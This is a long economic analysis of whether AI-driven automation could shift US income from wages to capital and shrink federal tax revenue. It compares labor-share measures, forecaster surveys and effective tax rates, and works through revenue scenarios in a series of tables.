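The most quoted US measure of the labor share comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which divides pay by output for businesses outside farming. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job site, puts this share at about 65 percent in the early 1950s. The newsletter Popular Information reported that it fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The BLS index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter, which implies a share of about 52.4 percent. The share therefore fell about one point between the early 1950s and 2000, and more than eleven points since.

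AI cannot explain most of that decline. The index implies a labor share of about 56 percent in 2017, so roughly eight of the eleven points were lost five years before ChatGPT appeared. Figures for a single quarter are also a weak guide because BLS revises them. It first estimated the share for early 2026 at 54.1 percent, then revised it to 53.7 percent.

Other measures of the labor share differ in level, and some also differ in trend. One reason is that statisticians have to decide how much of a self-employed person's income counts as pay. BLS credits the self-employed with wages for their work. A simpler measure counts only what employees receive. By that measure, labor's share of gross domestic income was 51 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal calculation reported by the World Socialist Web Site (2026). That figure covers the whole economy, including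 government and housing, so self-employment explains only part of the difference from the BLS figure.

Depreciation makes the largest difference to the argument. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, subtracts depreciation and production taxes from income before dividing it between labor and capital. It finds that labor's share is close to its long-run average of 69 percent. The share rose until the early 2000s, declined modestly and has since recovered.

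Both accounts can be correct. Suppose an economy produces $100, pays workers $60 and loses $15 to depreciation as equipment wears out. Labor gets 60 percent of gross income and 71 percent of the $85 left after depreciation. If companies then buy more chips and software that age quickly, depreciation might rise to $18 and pay fall to $58. Labor's share of gross income drops two points, while its share of net income stays at 71 percent. Michel's measure, the net share, is better for judging whether owners are gaining at workers' expense, but revenue can fall even when that share is steady. In this example pay falls by $2 and net profit by $1, so both tax bases shrink.

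Housing also complicates the comparison. National accounts treat a home as capital and count the rent that owners in effect pay themselves as capital income, so an expensive housing market can raise the capital share even if no machine replaces a worker. Trammell and Patel cite work by the economist Matthew Rognlie on Britain and France, where excluding housing and accounting properly for depreciation changes the measured trend in the capital share over the twentieth century. Owner-occupied homes do not explain the fall in the BLS measure of the labor share since 2000, because that measure leaves them out.

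The measured rate of decline also depends on the period chosen. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* reports that labor's share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023 and fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year on average. The 2023 figure, 57 percent, is at the bottom of that range, and averaging over 73 years hides how much of the decline is recent. On the BLS measure, the share has fallen by more than 0.4 percentage points a year since 2000.

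### Will it keep falling?

ITIF expects displaced workers to find new occupations because industrial machinery, computers and the Internet created some jobs as they eliminated others. It also says economic growth will outweigh small declines in the labor share, and calculates that the share would have to fall five points in one year to reduce revenue. The history is good evidence that automation does not usually cause mass unemployment, but weaker evidence about the labor share, which fell after 2000 even though the economy kept creating jobs.

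Michel argues that investment has mostly made workers more productive and raised their pay. He cites a review in which 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent, though in standard growth models the increase would be well under 1 percent. He also rightly notes that workers can become better off while their share of income declines, as long as the economy grows fast enough. A revenue forecaster has to compare pay with the baseline projection as well as with today's level. If pay rises but stays below the baseline, revenue would fall short even though nobody's wages had been cut.

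Trammell and Patel agree with Michel about the past. Additional machines add little without more workers to use them, so accumulating capital has tended to raise wages and lower the return on machines. They also accept that AI could increase the labor share if some important goods and services still needed people. But once robots and software can do everything workers do, the supply of workers no longer limits the use of additional machines, so owners can keep adding them and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. The essay gives no date for this. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a later essay by Trammell, notes that the labor share falls toward zero in every canonical model of sufficiently advanced automation, though some commentators dispute the argument.

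The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that the capital share could rise a long way and then stop. For it to reach 100 percent, he says, either people must have no advantage in any task or capital must keep accumulating forever. Capital keeps accumulating only if investors earn enough on each additional machine to cover its depreciation and the return they require for saving. Fast progress makes that harder because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, they must earn 33 percent a year on each additional machine, however many already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 50 to 80 percent of income.

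The 30 percent applies to cutting-edge AI hardware. Buildings and power lines last far longer, so the hurdle for capital as a whole would be lower, but Albrecht's logic doesn't depend on the exact number. In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, Bond and Kremens (2024) also find that even as automation approaches every task, capital takes all income only under a certain condition.

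For a ten-year revenue projection, it hardly matters whether the labor share eventually settles at 30 percent or at zero. Albrecht himself finds it plausible that AI will make it easier to substitute capital for labor and that the capital share will rise for a time. The disagreement that matters is over how much of what customers buy will still require people, with Albrecht, Trammell and Patel on one side and ITIF and Cato on the other. Historical evidence can't settle it, because nearly all of that evidence comes from machines that needed workers to run them.

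### The 2026 survey of economists and technologists

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants gave numerical forecasts of how they expected the US economy to develop, and then of how it would develop if AI progress by 2030 turned out to be slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid case, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do.

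The economists gave that case a 14 percent chance on average, compared with 47 percent for moderate progress and 39 percent for slow. Their median forecasts were:

| | Overall forecast, 2030 | If AI progress is rapid, 2030 | Overall forecast, 2050 | If AI progress is rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
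| Share of adults in the labor force | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |

*Growth rates are averages over the preceding five years. In January 2025, 62.6 percent of adults were in the labor force.*

The economists' forecasts varied widely around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, the 10th to 90th percentile range for annual growth up to 2030 was 0.7 to 4.6 percent overall and 1.2 to 6.4 percent with rapid AI progress. In the rapid case, the range for labor force participation in 2050 was about 45 to 65 percent. At the lower end, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

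Budget modelers have taken 2.5 percent productivity growth from this survey, but the survey's headline 2.5 percent is GDP growth, so the number needs care. Angelo (2026), in *AI could solve America’s $39 trillion debt crisis*, gives 2.5 percent as the economists' median for labor productivity growth from 2025 to 2030. According to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*, the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, used that rate in its modeling, compared with 1.8 percent over the last decade.

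Both figures can be right if the labor force barely grows. That is roughly what the economists' forecast implies, because falling participation reduces the labor force by about 0.5 percent a year while CBO expects the population to grow about 0.3 percent. But a modeler who combines 2.5 percent productivity growth with full employment, as the Budget Lab does in its most favorable case, will get faster GDP growth than the economists forecast. A modeler who enters 2.5 percent as TFP growth will be using more than twice the economists' median TFP forecast.

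The sample is another reason for caution. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3 percent finished the survey. Only about a third of the economists were from North America, although weighting the answers for experience and location changed the main results little. The four main outcomes were GDP, TFP, labor force participation and the concentration of wealth, so a modeler needs another source for the labor share.

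### Have forecasters underestimated AI?

Participants finished the survey before most of the AI progress of 2026. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research. They extrapolated from this speed-up in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028.

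These forecasts change quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later raised to 75 percent. As recently as August, the chance of a speed-up as large as the one they now infer was less than 4 percent even in the group's most aggressive model. The latest date is a poor basis for a baseline, but the survey's 14 percent for rapid progress by 2030 now looks low.

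Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supports that reading. He compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. However, most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

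The forecasters have a poor record on AI's capabilities but, so far, a good one on its economic effects. The survey separates the two, so someone who is certain that AI progress will be rapid can use the economists' forecasts for that case, which raise GDP growth up to 2030 only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. The economists expect modest effects because electricity and computers took decades to spread, and because energy and chips are in short supply. Those delays might be shorter for software that can install itself and work unsupervised, and the survey did not cover AI that could do all white-collar work by 2027.

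### Four scenarios for a revenue projection

Dynan and colleagues offer four ready-made scenarios. In the first, TFP grows 0.5 percentage points a year faster than CBO projects and everyone's income rises in proportion. The second has the same growth, but all the gains go to the top fifth of earners and owners. The third adds a 2 percent reduction in the number of workers. In the fourth, TFP grows a full point faster, there are 6 percent fewer workers, and all the additional income goes to owners in the top fifth. Dynan and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

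Their fourth scenario reduces the wage base less than the fall in the labor share suggests. If GDP ends up about 10 percent above the baseline after a decade and owners receive the whole increase, the labor share falls from 60 percent to 54.5 percent, but total pay stays at its baseline level. A revenue forecaster also needs a case in which total pay falls below the baseline. The scenarios below use their growth and employment figures and add explicit changes in the labor share.

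| Scenario | Extra TFP growth per year | Labor share after ten years | Workers | Timing | Total pay after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | None | 60% | As in baseline | None | As in baseline |
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | 60% | As in baseline | Even | 5% higher |
| Shift to capital | 0.5 points | 55% | 2% fewer | Even | 4% lower |
| Rapid automation | 1 point | 50% | 6% fewer | Mostly in the first five years | 8% lower |

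*All changes are relative to CBO's baseline, which already includes 0.1 points a year from AI. The pay figures assume that 0.5 points of extra TFP growth makes GDP 5 percent larger after a decade, as Dynan and colleagues estimate, and that a full point has twice the effect. They also assume that capital or longer hours make up for the missing workers.*

The little-change case matches what ITIF and Michel would expect for the labor share, with growth close to Acemoglu's estimate. It could occur even if AI meets technical expectations, because public resistance could slow adoption or AI could replace earlier technologies as the source of ordinary growth. Dynan and colleagues mention both possibilities and cite research showing that US output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years.

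The growth rate in the shared growth scenario is close to the survey's median. The surveyed economists expect total factor productivity (TFP) to grow 1.2 percent a year up to 2030, about 0.4 percentage points more than CBO does. The labor share holds steady in this scenario because people are still needed to provide much of what customers want, so their pay keeps up with output.

The shift to capital scenario deliberately has the same growth rate, so any difference in revenue between the two scenarios comes from who receives the income and how many people work. A five-point fall in the labor share over ten years is only slightly faster than the average since 2000 on the BLS measure, so this scenario does not depend on a breakthrough in AI. It would be a reasonable central case for anyone who expects the trend of the past quarter century to continue, whereas CBO projects a nearly flat wage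 share.

The rapid automation scenario is for readers who take the AI Futures Project's dates seriously but expect companies to need several years to reorganize. Its growth rate is slightly below the survey's rapid case, and its labor share is where Albrecht's range for a plateau begins. A harsher version could lower the labor share to 30 percent. Much more extreme assumptions would make a budget projection meaningless. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios in which the economy grows 18 or even 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the economy would double in less than three years, and Congress would be very unlikely to leave the tax code unchanged.

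To apply any of these to CBO's figures, an analyst should scale wages in proportion to the labor share. If the labor share fell from 60 to 55 percent, a drop of one-twelfth, wages and salaries would fall from 42.1 to 38.6 percent of GDP. Subtracting the full five points would give 37.1 percent and overstate the loss by more than 40 percent.

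## How much tax a dollar of wages and a dollar of capital income yield

When a projection moves income from wages to capital, the change in revenue depends on how much tax a dollar of each yields. The top federal rates of 37 percent on wages, 21 percent on corporate profit and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains are a poor guide. Few workers pay 37 percent on much of their income, and a large part of capital income is taxed at the other two rates only later or not at all.

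The effective rates used so far are averages, the tax paid in a year as a share of that year's income. A marginal effective rate measures the share of the return on a new investment that will go in tax over the investment's life, with later tax discounted to its value today. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) warns that the average rate can mislead anyone judging whether an investment is worth making, because it mixes old investments with new ones. But a revenue forecaster needs to estimate how much tax the Treasury will collect in particular years, and the marginal rate doesn't show when the tax is paid.

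### A dollar of wages

For most workers, the payroll tax takes more than the income tax. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the average income tax rate at close to 10 percent for people below the 95th percentile of earnings. The two halves of the payroll tax add 15.3 percent. On a $60,000 salary, the two taxes together come to about $15,200, or 25 percent. For top earners, the Social Security part of the payroll tax no longer applies to each extra dollar, but income tax and Medicare tax together take 40.8 percent of it.

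Averaged across all workers, a dollar of wages yields roughly 27 cents in tax, based on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) baseline. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) puts wages and salaries at 42.0 percent of GDP, or about $13.4 trillion. Payroll taxes plus two-thirds of the individual income tax come to about $3.66 trillion. The 27-cent estimate is slightly too high because the payroll tax figure includes tax on the self-employed, whose earnings are not in the wage figure.

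Michel cites a much lower Treasury estimate, an average federal rate on labor of 17 percent across the two taxes. Part of the gap may come from the choice of denominator. The 27 cents falls to about 22 when measured against total compensation, which includes untaxed benefits such as health insurance, instead of wages. The scenarios in the previous section scale wages and salaries, so 27 cents is the right figure for them. But it is an average, and the Treasury would lose considerably more per dollar of lost pay if AI displaced mainly senior lawyers and engineers than if it displaced call-center staff.

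### Where capital income escapes or postpones tax

The first loss comes when a company buys equipment. Federal law lets it deduct the whole cost immediately, although the equipment will earn money for years. Suppose investors require a 10 percent return, and a company pays $100 for a server that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless. At a 21 percent tax rate, the deduction saves the company $21 now, and a year later it owes $23.10 on the $110. The extra $2.10 is 10 percent interest on the $21, so in present value the government collects nothing. The server has earned only a normal return, which just covers the cost of funding the investment. If it brought in $150, the extra $40 would be excess profit, and the company would owe the full 21 percent on it, or $8.40.

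The Treasury collects $21 less in the first year and $23.10 more in the second. If the company's purchases of such servers grow by more than 10 percent a year, each year's deductions exceed the income from the servers it already has, and the business shows a tax loss throughout the expansion. A ten-year projection that mostly covers the expansion would therefore show less revenue than the marginal rate implies.

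In 2025, Congress made immediate write-offs permanent for most equipment and software, restored them for research, and extended them to factories. The table shows the effect on marginal tax rates, which include tax on shareholders and lenders. The figures come from the same report and from the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025).

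| New corporate investment | Before the 2025 law | After | After, funded by shares | After, funded by debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% | 9.3% | −21.2% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% | −30.3% | −146.4% |
| Factories | 23.5% | 1.8% | 7.8% | −23.3% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.8% | 2.8% |

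*The first two columns assume the usual corporate mix of about one-third debt and two-thirds shares. A negative rate is a net subsidy.*

Research has a negative rate because companies can both write it off and claim a tax credit for it. An AI developer's largest investments therefore fall mostly in the rows with the lowest rates. The main exception is probably the data center building, since the new write-off covers only buildings used to manufacture, produce or refine physical goods.

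Debt lowers the rate further. A company deducts the interest it pays, but many lenders owe little or no tax on that interest, for example because they hold the bonds in retirement accounts. A company can deduct interest only up to 30 percent of its earnings, but the 2025 law loosened that limit by measuring earnings before depreciation. A company with $100 of earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and $60 of depreciation, could previously deduct at most $12 of interest and can now deduct up to $30. The change most helps companies whose equipment loses value quickly, as AI chips do.

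Shareholders can postpone their own tax by not selling. If an investor's shares rise 7 percent a year and she sells after 20 years, she pays 23.8 percent of the gain. But because the money she would have paid in tax each year has been earning returns, she ends up as well off as if she had paid about 15 percent of each year's gain. The Treasury receives nothing until year 20, outside any ten-year projection. If she dies before selling, it may never collect income tax on the gain up to that point, because her heirs can treat the value at her death as their purchase price.

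Many shareholders owe no tax on gains. Retirement accounts pay nothing as their investments grow, though savers usually owe income tax on what they withdraw. Foundations and university endowments pay far less than individuals, and foreign investors generally owe no US tax on gains from American shares. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, US households and the nonprofits serving them directly owned 58 percent of corporate equity in 1981 and 37 percent in 2018. They put the average tax on long-term gains and qualified dividends at 18 percent. If only 37 percent of shares face that rate and the rest are untaxed, the average rate over all shares is less than 7 percent.

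Companies can also move profits abroad. Dynan and colleagues note that companies reduce their taxes by using the rules on intellectual property and on where income and costs arise, and that digital businesses may be especially able to do this. An AI model is intellectual property, so a developer could have a foreign subsidiary own the rights to it and collect customers' fees. The US taxes much of that foreign income, but at a reduced rate.

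### A fast-growing company that may owe little

A company can have large revenue and owe little corporate tax, because the tax is charged on profit. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter and still made an operating loss.

A company with no taxable profit owes no corporate income tax, and it can carry its losses forward to reduce later bills. Under current law, those losses can offset up to 80 percent of taxable income in a year. Suppose a developer has accumulated $6 billion of tax losses and then starts earning $5 billion a year. In the first profitable year, it pays tax on $1 billion and owes $210 million, an effective rate of 4.2 percent. In the second year, it uses the remaining $2 billion of losses and pays 12.6 percent. It pays the full 21 percent starting in the third year.

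The Treasury still collects some tax on the pay of a developer's employees and on its suppliers' profits, though the suppliers may also be deducting the cost of new chips. A forecaster who multiplied AI developers' revenue, or their rising stock market value, by the 21 percent corporate tax rate would get a figure that is far too high for years.

### The 15 percent estimate

Dynan and colleagues combine most of these effects into a single rate for the capital income that AI will generate. They start with CBO's estimates of marginal rates on new investments that earn only a normal return. These rates are about 6 percent for equipment and, after the next few years, 21 percent for business structures. They use 10 percent as a rough average, which implies that about three-quarters of the investment is equipment. The Congressional Research Service estimates a similar rate, 10.9 percent, for all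 corporate assets.

Excess profit and income from existing assets face a higher rate because the write-off does not shelter excess profit, and owners of existing assets may have used up their deductions. Corporate tax takes 21 cents of each dollar. Dynan and colleagues put the effective tax on the owners' gains at 9 percent, so the owners keep 91 percent of the remaining 79 cents, or about 72 cents. The total tax is about 28 percent (1 − 0.91 × 0.79).

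They then assume that half of AI's capital income will be normal returns on new investment and half will be excess profit or income from existing assets, so they average the 10 and 28 percent rates to get 19 percent. Finally, they lower this to 15 percent to account for tax evasion.

Only the 21 percent corporate rate is law, and CBO's two rates are model estimates. The other inputs are judgments. The 9 percent rate on gains, for example, is one-third of 25.9 percent, the average federal tax rate for the highest-income fifth of households. Dividing by three is a rough allowance for gains that owners realize late or hold until death. The starting point is odd, because the 25.9 percent already includes payroll and corporate taxes, but starting from the 23.8 percent top rate on gains would lower the 28 percent by less than a point. Other changes matter more:

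| Change to the calculation | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 15% |
| All the income is normal return on new investment | 10% | 8% |
| Three-quarters is excess profit or from existing assets | 24% | 19% |
| All of it is excess profit or from existing assets | 28% | 22% |
| All new investment is in equipment | 17% | 13% |
| Only 37 percent of shares face the tax on gains | 17% | 13% |
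| Shareholders sell nothing during the projection | 16% | 12% |
| Shareholders pay 23.8 percent on gains every year | 25% | 20% |

*The alternatives are calculated from the published inputs. Each row changes one assumption and reduces the result for evasion by the same proportion, about a fifth.*

The estimate is most sensitive to the split between normal returns and excess profit, which is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it. If a few developers keep rivals out and charge high prices, much of AI's income will be excess profit. If many companies sell similar models, competition will push returns toward normal and the tax rate toward 8 percent. An even split is a reasonable central estimate because nobody knows the true split, but that uncertainty is also a good reason to run the calculation at both ends of the range.

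In their fourth scenario, Dynan and colleagues tax the additional income at 15 percent instead of the 25.9 percent they use when income gains go to both workers and owners. This cuts the tax on that income by 42 percent, so debt falls by less. They don't adjust for the pay that displaced workers lose, reasoning that many of those workers may have low wages and an average income tax rate close to or below the rate on capital. That is plausible for the income tax, but payroll tax applies from the first dollar of wages, so a forecaster should count the loss.

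### Taxes on labor and machines since 2000

Acemoglu and colleagues made the best-known comparison of the two sides. They wanted to know whether the tax system encourages companies to automate, so they measured the tax on employing a person and the tax on using a machine. For labor they got 25.5 percent. For equipment and software they got about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. (Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?*, a summary of the research, gives more than 28.5 percent for labor, but the published paper uses 25.5.)

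The labor figure combines payroll and income tax with an adjustment for benefits, which workers value at about 65 cents per dollar that employers spend. The 35-cent gap discourages work as a tax would but raises no revenue. Acemoglu and colleagues also give a higher estimate of 33.5 percent, which includes the welfare and disability payments that people lose when they take a job. Those payments count as government spending, so a revenue forecaster should leave them out.

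The estimated tax rate on capital is based on the taxes that companies, shareholders, lenders and owners of unincorporated businesses actually pay, adjusted for write-offs. About half of its decline since 2000 came from more generous write-offs, and lower taxes on corporations account for much of the rest. The estimated average rate on corporations subject to the corporate tax fell from 35 percent in 2000 to 17.5 percent in 2018.

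The 5 percent rate did not last, because the 2017 law cut the share of equipment costs that companies could deduct immediately to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025, and required them to spread research costs over five years from 2022. The 2025 law reversed both changes. The Congressional Research Service's figures of 3.3 percent for equipment and 1.8 percent for software suggest that the tax on new machines is again very low, though they are based on a different method and are not directly comparable with the earlier 5 percent.

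### Does the tax code favor capital?

Michel argues that most careful estimates put the overall tax burdens on labor and capital close together. ITIF's *How MIT's "Work of the Future" Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) also rejects an MIT report's account of relative taxes on labor and machinery. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the case against automation leaves out what workers can do once a machine has freed them from a task.

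Michel first argues that letting companies deduct a machine immediately is equal treatment, not a subsidy, because they already deduct wages in full in the year they pay them. That is correct for the company, but the Treasury can still collect less revenue when the company buys a machine instead of paying wages. When a company deducts $100 of wages, an employee reports $100 of taxable pay. When it deducts a $100 server, the seller reports $100 of sales but subtracts its own costs, and some of the profit and pay from producing the server may be earned in another country.

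Michel also says that the 5 percent figure comes largely from mishandling the timing of deductions. The economist Eric Zwick raised a similar concern in a comment published with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. Write-offs change the timing of deductions but not their total, so some of the revenue lost in the year of purchase comes back later, and the benefit to companies is small when interest rates are low. This criticism of the method is fair, but Michel's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The Congressional Research Service model includes those later tax payments at their present value and still produces rates of 3.3 and 1.8 percent. Zwick himself considered it relatively uncontroversial that the tax burden on capital had fallen.

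Michel's argument has better support when both layers of tax on corporate profit are counted. At the top rates, corporate tax and dividend tax together take 39.8 percent of profit, nearly as much as the 40.8 percent top rate on wages. But the 39.8 percent applies only if the corporation promptly pays the profit to a taxable shareholder in the top bracket. A pension fund bears only the corporate tax, and the same may be true of a founder who never sells their shares. Michel also cites a 2022 study in which average effective tax rates on investment generally fall between the mid-20s and mid-30s, but the study predates the latest write-offs.

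Partnerships and other businesses that pay no corporate tax fit his argument well. The Congressional Research Service estimates that their owners pay an average of 28.3 percent on an additional dollar of taxable income. If a law firm replaced junior lawyers with software and the partners kept the savings, federal revenue might hardly change.

Two of Michel's arguments concern fairness and incentives more than revenue. One is that workers bear the employer's half of the payroll tax through lower pay, so it doesn't penalize companies for hiring. Even if that's true, the Treasury loses both halves when the job disappears. The other is that taxing the normal return on savings amounts to taxing wages twice, once when people earn them and again when they invest them. Many economists accept that reasoning, and a tax system built on it would exempt normal returns and tax excess profit like wages.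 The current system already comes close to exempting normal returns on equipment and software, so if income shifted from wages to those returns, the government would lose most of the tax it used to collect on that income.

Which side is right therefore depends on what kind of capital income AI produces. If a dollar of wages yields 27 cents of tax and a dollar of capital income yields 15 cents, the Treasury loses about 12 cents on each dollar that shifts from wages to capital. If all the new capital income were excess profit or came from existing assets, the loss would be about 5 cents, and Michel would be nearly right. If it were all normal return on new investment, the loss would be about 19 cents.

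## Calculating the revenue change, with a worked example

How much revenue the government loses depends on how many dollars move from labor to capital, how differently it taxes the two, and how much the economy grows in the meantime. An analyst has to combine these by hand. CBO publishes a workbook for testing alternative economic assumptions, but it lets users change only productivity growth, labor force growth, interest rates and inflation. The formula is short:

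Revenue = GDP × (labor share × labor rate + capital share × capital rate)

The labor rate is the tax collected per dollar of labor income, and the capital rate is the tax collected per dollar of everything else in GDP. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so every point that labor loses goes to capital. The government loses the labor rate on that point and gains the capital rate, which gives:

Revenue lost, as a share of GDP = fall in labor share × (labor rate − capital rate)

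*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the European Union, using tax rates of 37 cents per euro of labor income and 19.6 cents per euro of capital income. In its main scenario, automation lowers the labor share by about 4.5 points, which reduces tax revenue by 0.79 percent of value added, a measure close to GDP. The gap between the two rates ranges from about 7 cents in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 cents in Slovakia, so the same shift reduces revenue, as a share of value added, about four times as much in Slovakia as in those two countries.

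### Rates for the United States in 2026

The example assumes a labor share of 57 percent, the figure ITIF uses. In CBO's projection for 2026, payroll taxes are 5.7 percent of GDP, and two-thirds of the individual income tax is another 5.7 percent. Dividing the total, 11.4 percent, by the labor share gives 20 cents of tax per dollar of labor income. The corporate tax and the remaining third of the individual income tax total 4.2 percent of GDP, or just under 10 cents per dollar of capital income. With rates of 20 and 10 cents, the formula gives revenue of 15.7 percent of GDP, close to CBO's projection of 15.6 percent for these taxes.

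These rates are illustrative. The labor rate is lower than the 27 cents per dollar of wages calculated earlier because labor income also includes untaxed benefits. The capital rate is low partly because the capital share includes depreciation, which is untaxed. Counting four-fifths of the income tax as labor tax, as Korinek and Lockwood do, would change the labor rate to 22 cents and the capital rate to 7 cents, widening the gap from 10 cents to 15.

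The example assigns a third of individual income tax to capital, but much of that third has little to do with shareholders. *How the US Tax Code Subsidizes Artificial Cognition*, a View from the Peak newsletter article, cites a Tax Policy Center estimate that long-term gains and qualified dividends yielded about $271 billion of individual income tax in 2025. That is about a tenth of all individual income tax. Most of the difference is tax on pensions, interest and the profits of unincorporated businesses.

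### A five-point fall in the labor share

Suppose the labor share falls from 57 to 52 percent while GDP stays at $32 trillion. Labor income drops by $1.6 trillion, and the tax on it by $320 billion. Capital income rises by the same amount, and the tax on it by $160 billion. Total revenue falls by $160 billion, from 15.7 to 15.2 percent of GDP.

Break-even growth is the extra GDP needed to return revenue to its starting level. Here it is 15.7 divided by 15.2, minus one, or about 3.3 percent. That is roughly $1 trillion of additional GDP each year, on top of the growth already in the baseline. Reaching it over a decade would take about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, three times what CBO expects from AI. The growth also has to be in dollars. If AI raised output by 3.3 percent and competition lowered prices by as much, GDP in dollars would not change and none of the lost revenue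 would come back.

Payroll tax falls by about 9 percent, because labor income falls by 5/57. On CBO's projection, that is $160 billion, the same as the whole net loss. The two match because the 20 cents of tax on each dollar of labor income is 10 cents of payroll tax and 10 cents of income tax, and the 10 cents of tax on capital replaces only the income tax. Even with 3.3 percent more growth, payroll tax is still down about 6 percent, and other taxes make up the difference.

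The next table applies the formula to the four earlier scenarios. The labor share starts at 57 percent instead of 60 and falls in the same proportion.

| Scenario after ten years | GDP | Labor share | Revenue, share of GDP | Revenue | Payroll tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little change | As in baseline | 57.0% | 15.7% | As in baseline | As in baseline |
| Shared growth | 5% higher | 57.0% | 15.7% | 5.0% higher | 5% higher |
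| Shift to capital | 5% higher | 52.3% | 15.2% | 1.8% higher | 4% lower |
| Rapid automation | 10% higher | 47.5% | 14.8% | 3.3% higher | 8% lower |

*Changes are relative to the baseline. Revenue means individual income, payroll and corporate taxes.*

In the last two scenarios, total revenue exceeds the baseline even though total pay falls below it. But the shift to capital eliminates almost two-thirds of the revenue gain that the same growth would bring if everyone shared it. The Budget Lab at Yale also found that a shift toward capital would cut the revenue gain from rapid AI growth by roughly half, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026).

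All of these results assume that the extra capital income yields 10 cents in tax per dollar, the average for existing capital income. New income from AI could yield more or less. The following table shows the results of the five-point fall at other tax rates on the shifted income, including the 8, 15 and 22 cents from the previous section.

| Tax per extra dollar of capital income | Change in revenue | Break-even growth |
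|---|---|---|
| None | −$320 billion | 6.8% |
| 8 cents | −$192 billion | 4.0% |
| 10 cents | −$160 billion | 3.3% |
| 15 cents | −$80 billion | 1.6% |
| 20 cents | None | None needed |
| 22 cents | +$32 billion | None needed |

The 20-cent row is close to the estimate in the Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, which puts average tax rates on both labor and capital at about 20 percent, half of a 40 percent top rate. If those rates apply to the income AI creates, the shift from wages to capital does not reduce revenue.

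The zero row is a bigger concern for countries that buy their AI from abroad. In *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, Ieong, Saputra and colleagues note that a government can lose the right to tax profits altogether if those profits go to foreign companies. In their simulations of an average OECD country, revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower.

### Which workers lose pay

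If a projection uses a single tax rate for labor, a dollar of lost pay reduces revenue by the same amount whether a lawyer or a clerk loses it. The table below shows the tax on $400,000 of pay under 2026 law for single people with no other income who claim the standard deduction. When the employer keeps the pay as profit, the government collects 15 cents of tax on each dollar.

| What happens to $400,000 of pay | Income tax on pay | Payroll tax | Tax on new profit | Net change |
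|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lawyer earning $400,000 loses her job | −103 | −36 | +60 | −79 |
| Four analysts earning $100,000 lose their jobs | −53 | −61 | +60 | −54 |
| Eight clerks earning $50,000 lose their jobs | −31 | −61 | +60 | −32 |
| The four analysts find new jobs at $70,000 | −26 | −18 | +60 | +15 |
| The clerks' pay goes to one engineer instead | +73 | −25 | None | +48 |

*Thousands of dollars a year. Rows may not add up because of rounding. The calculation leaves out the employer's saving on its half of the payroll tax, which would also become profit.*

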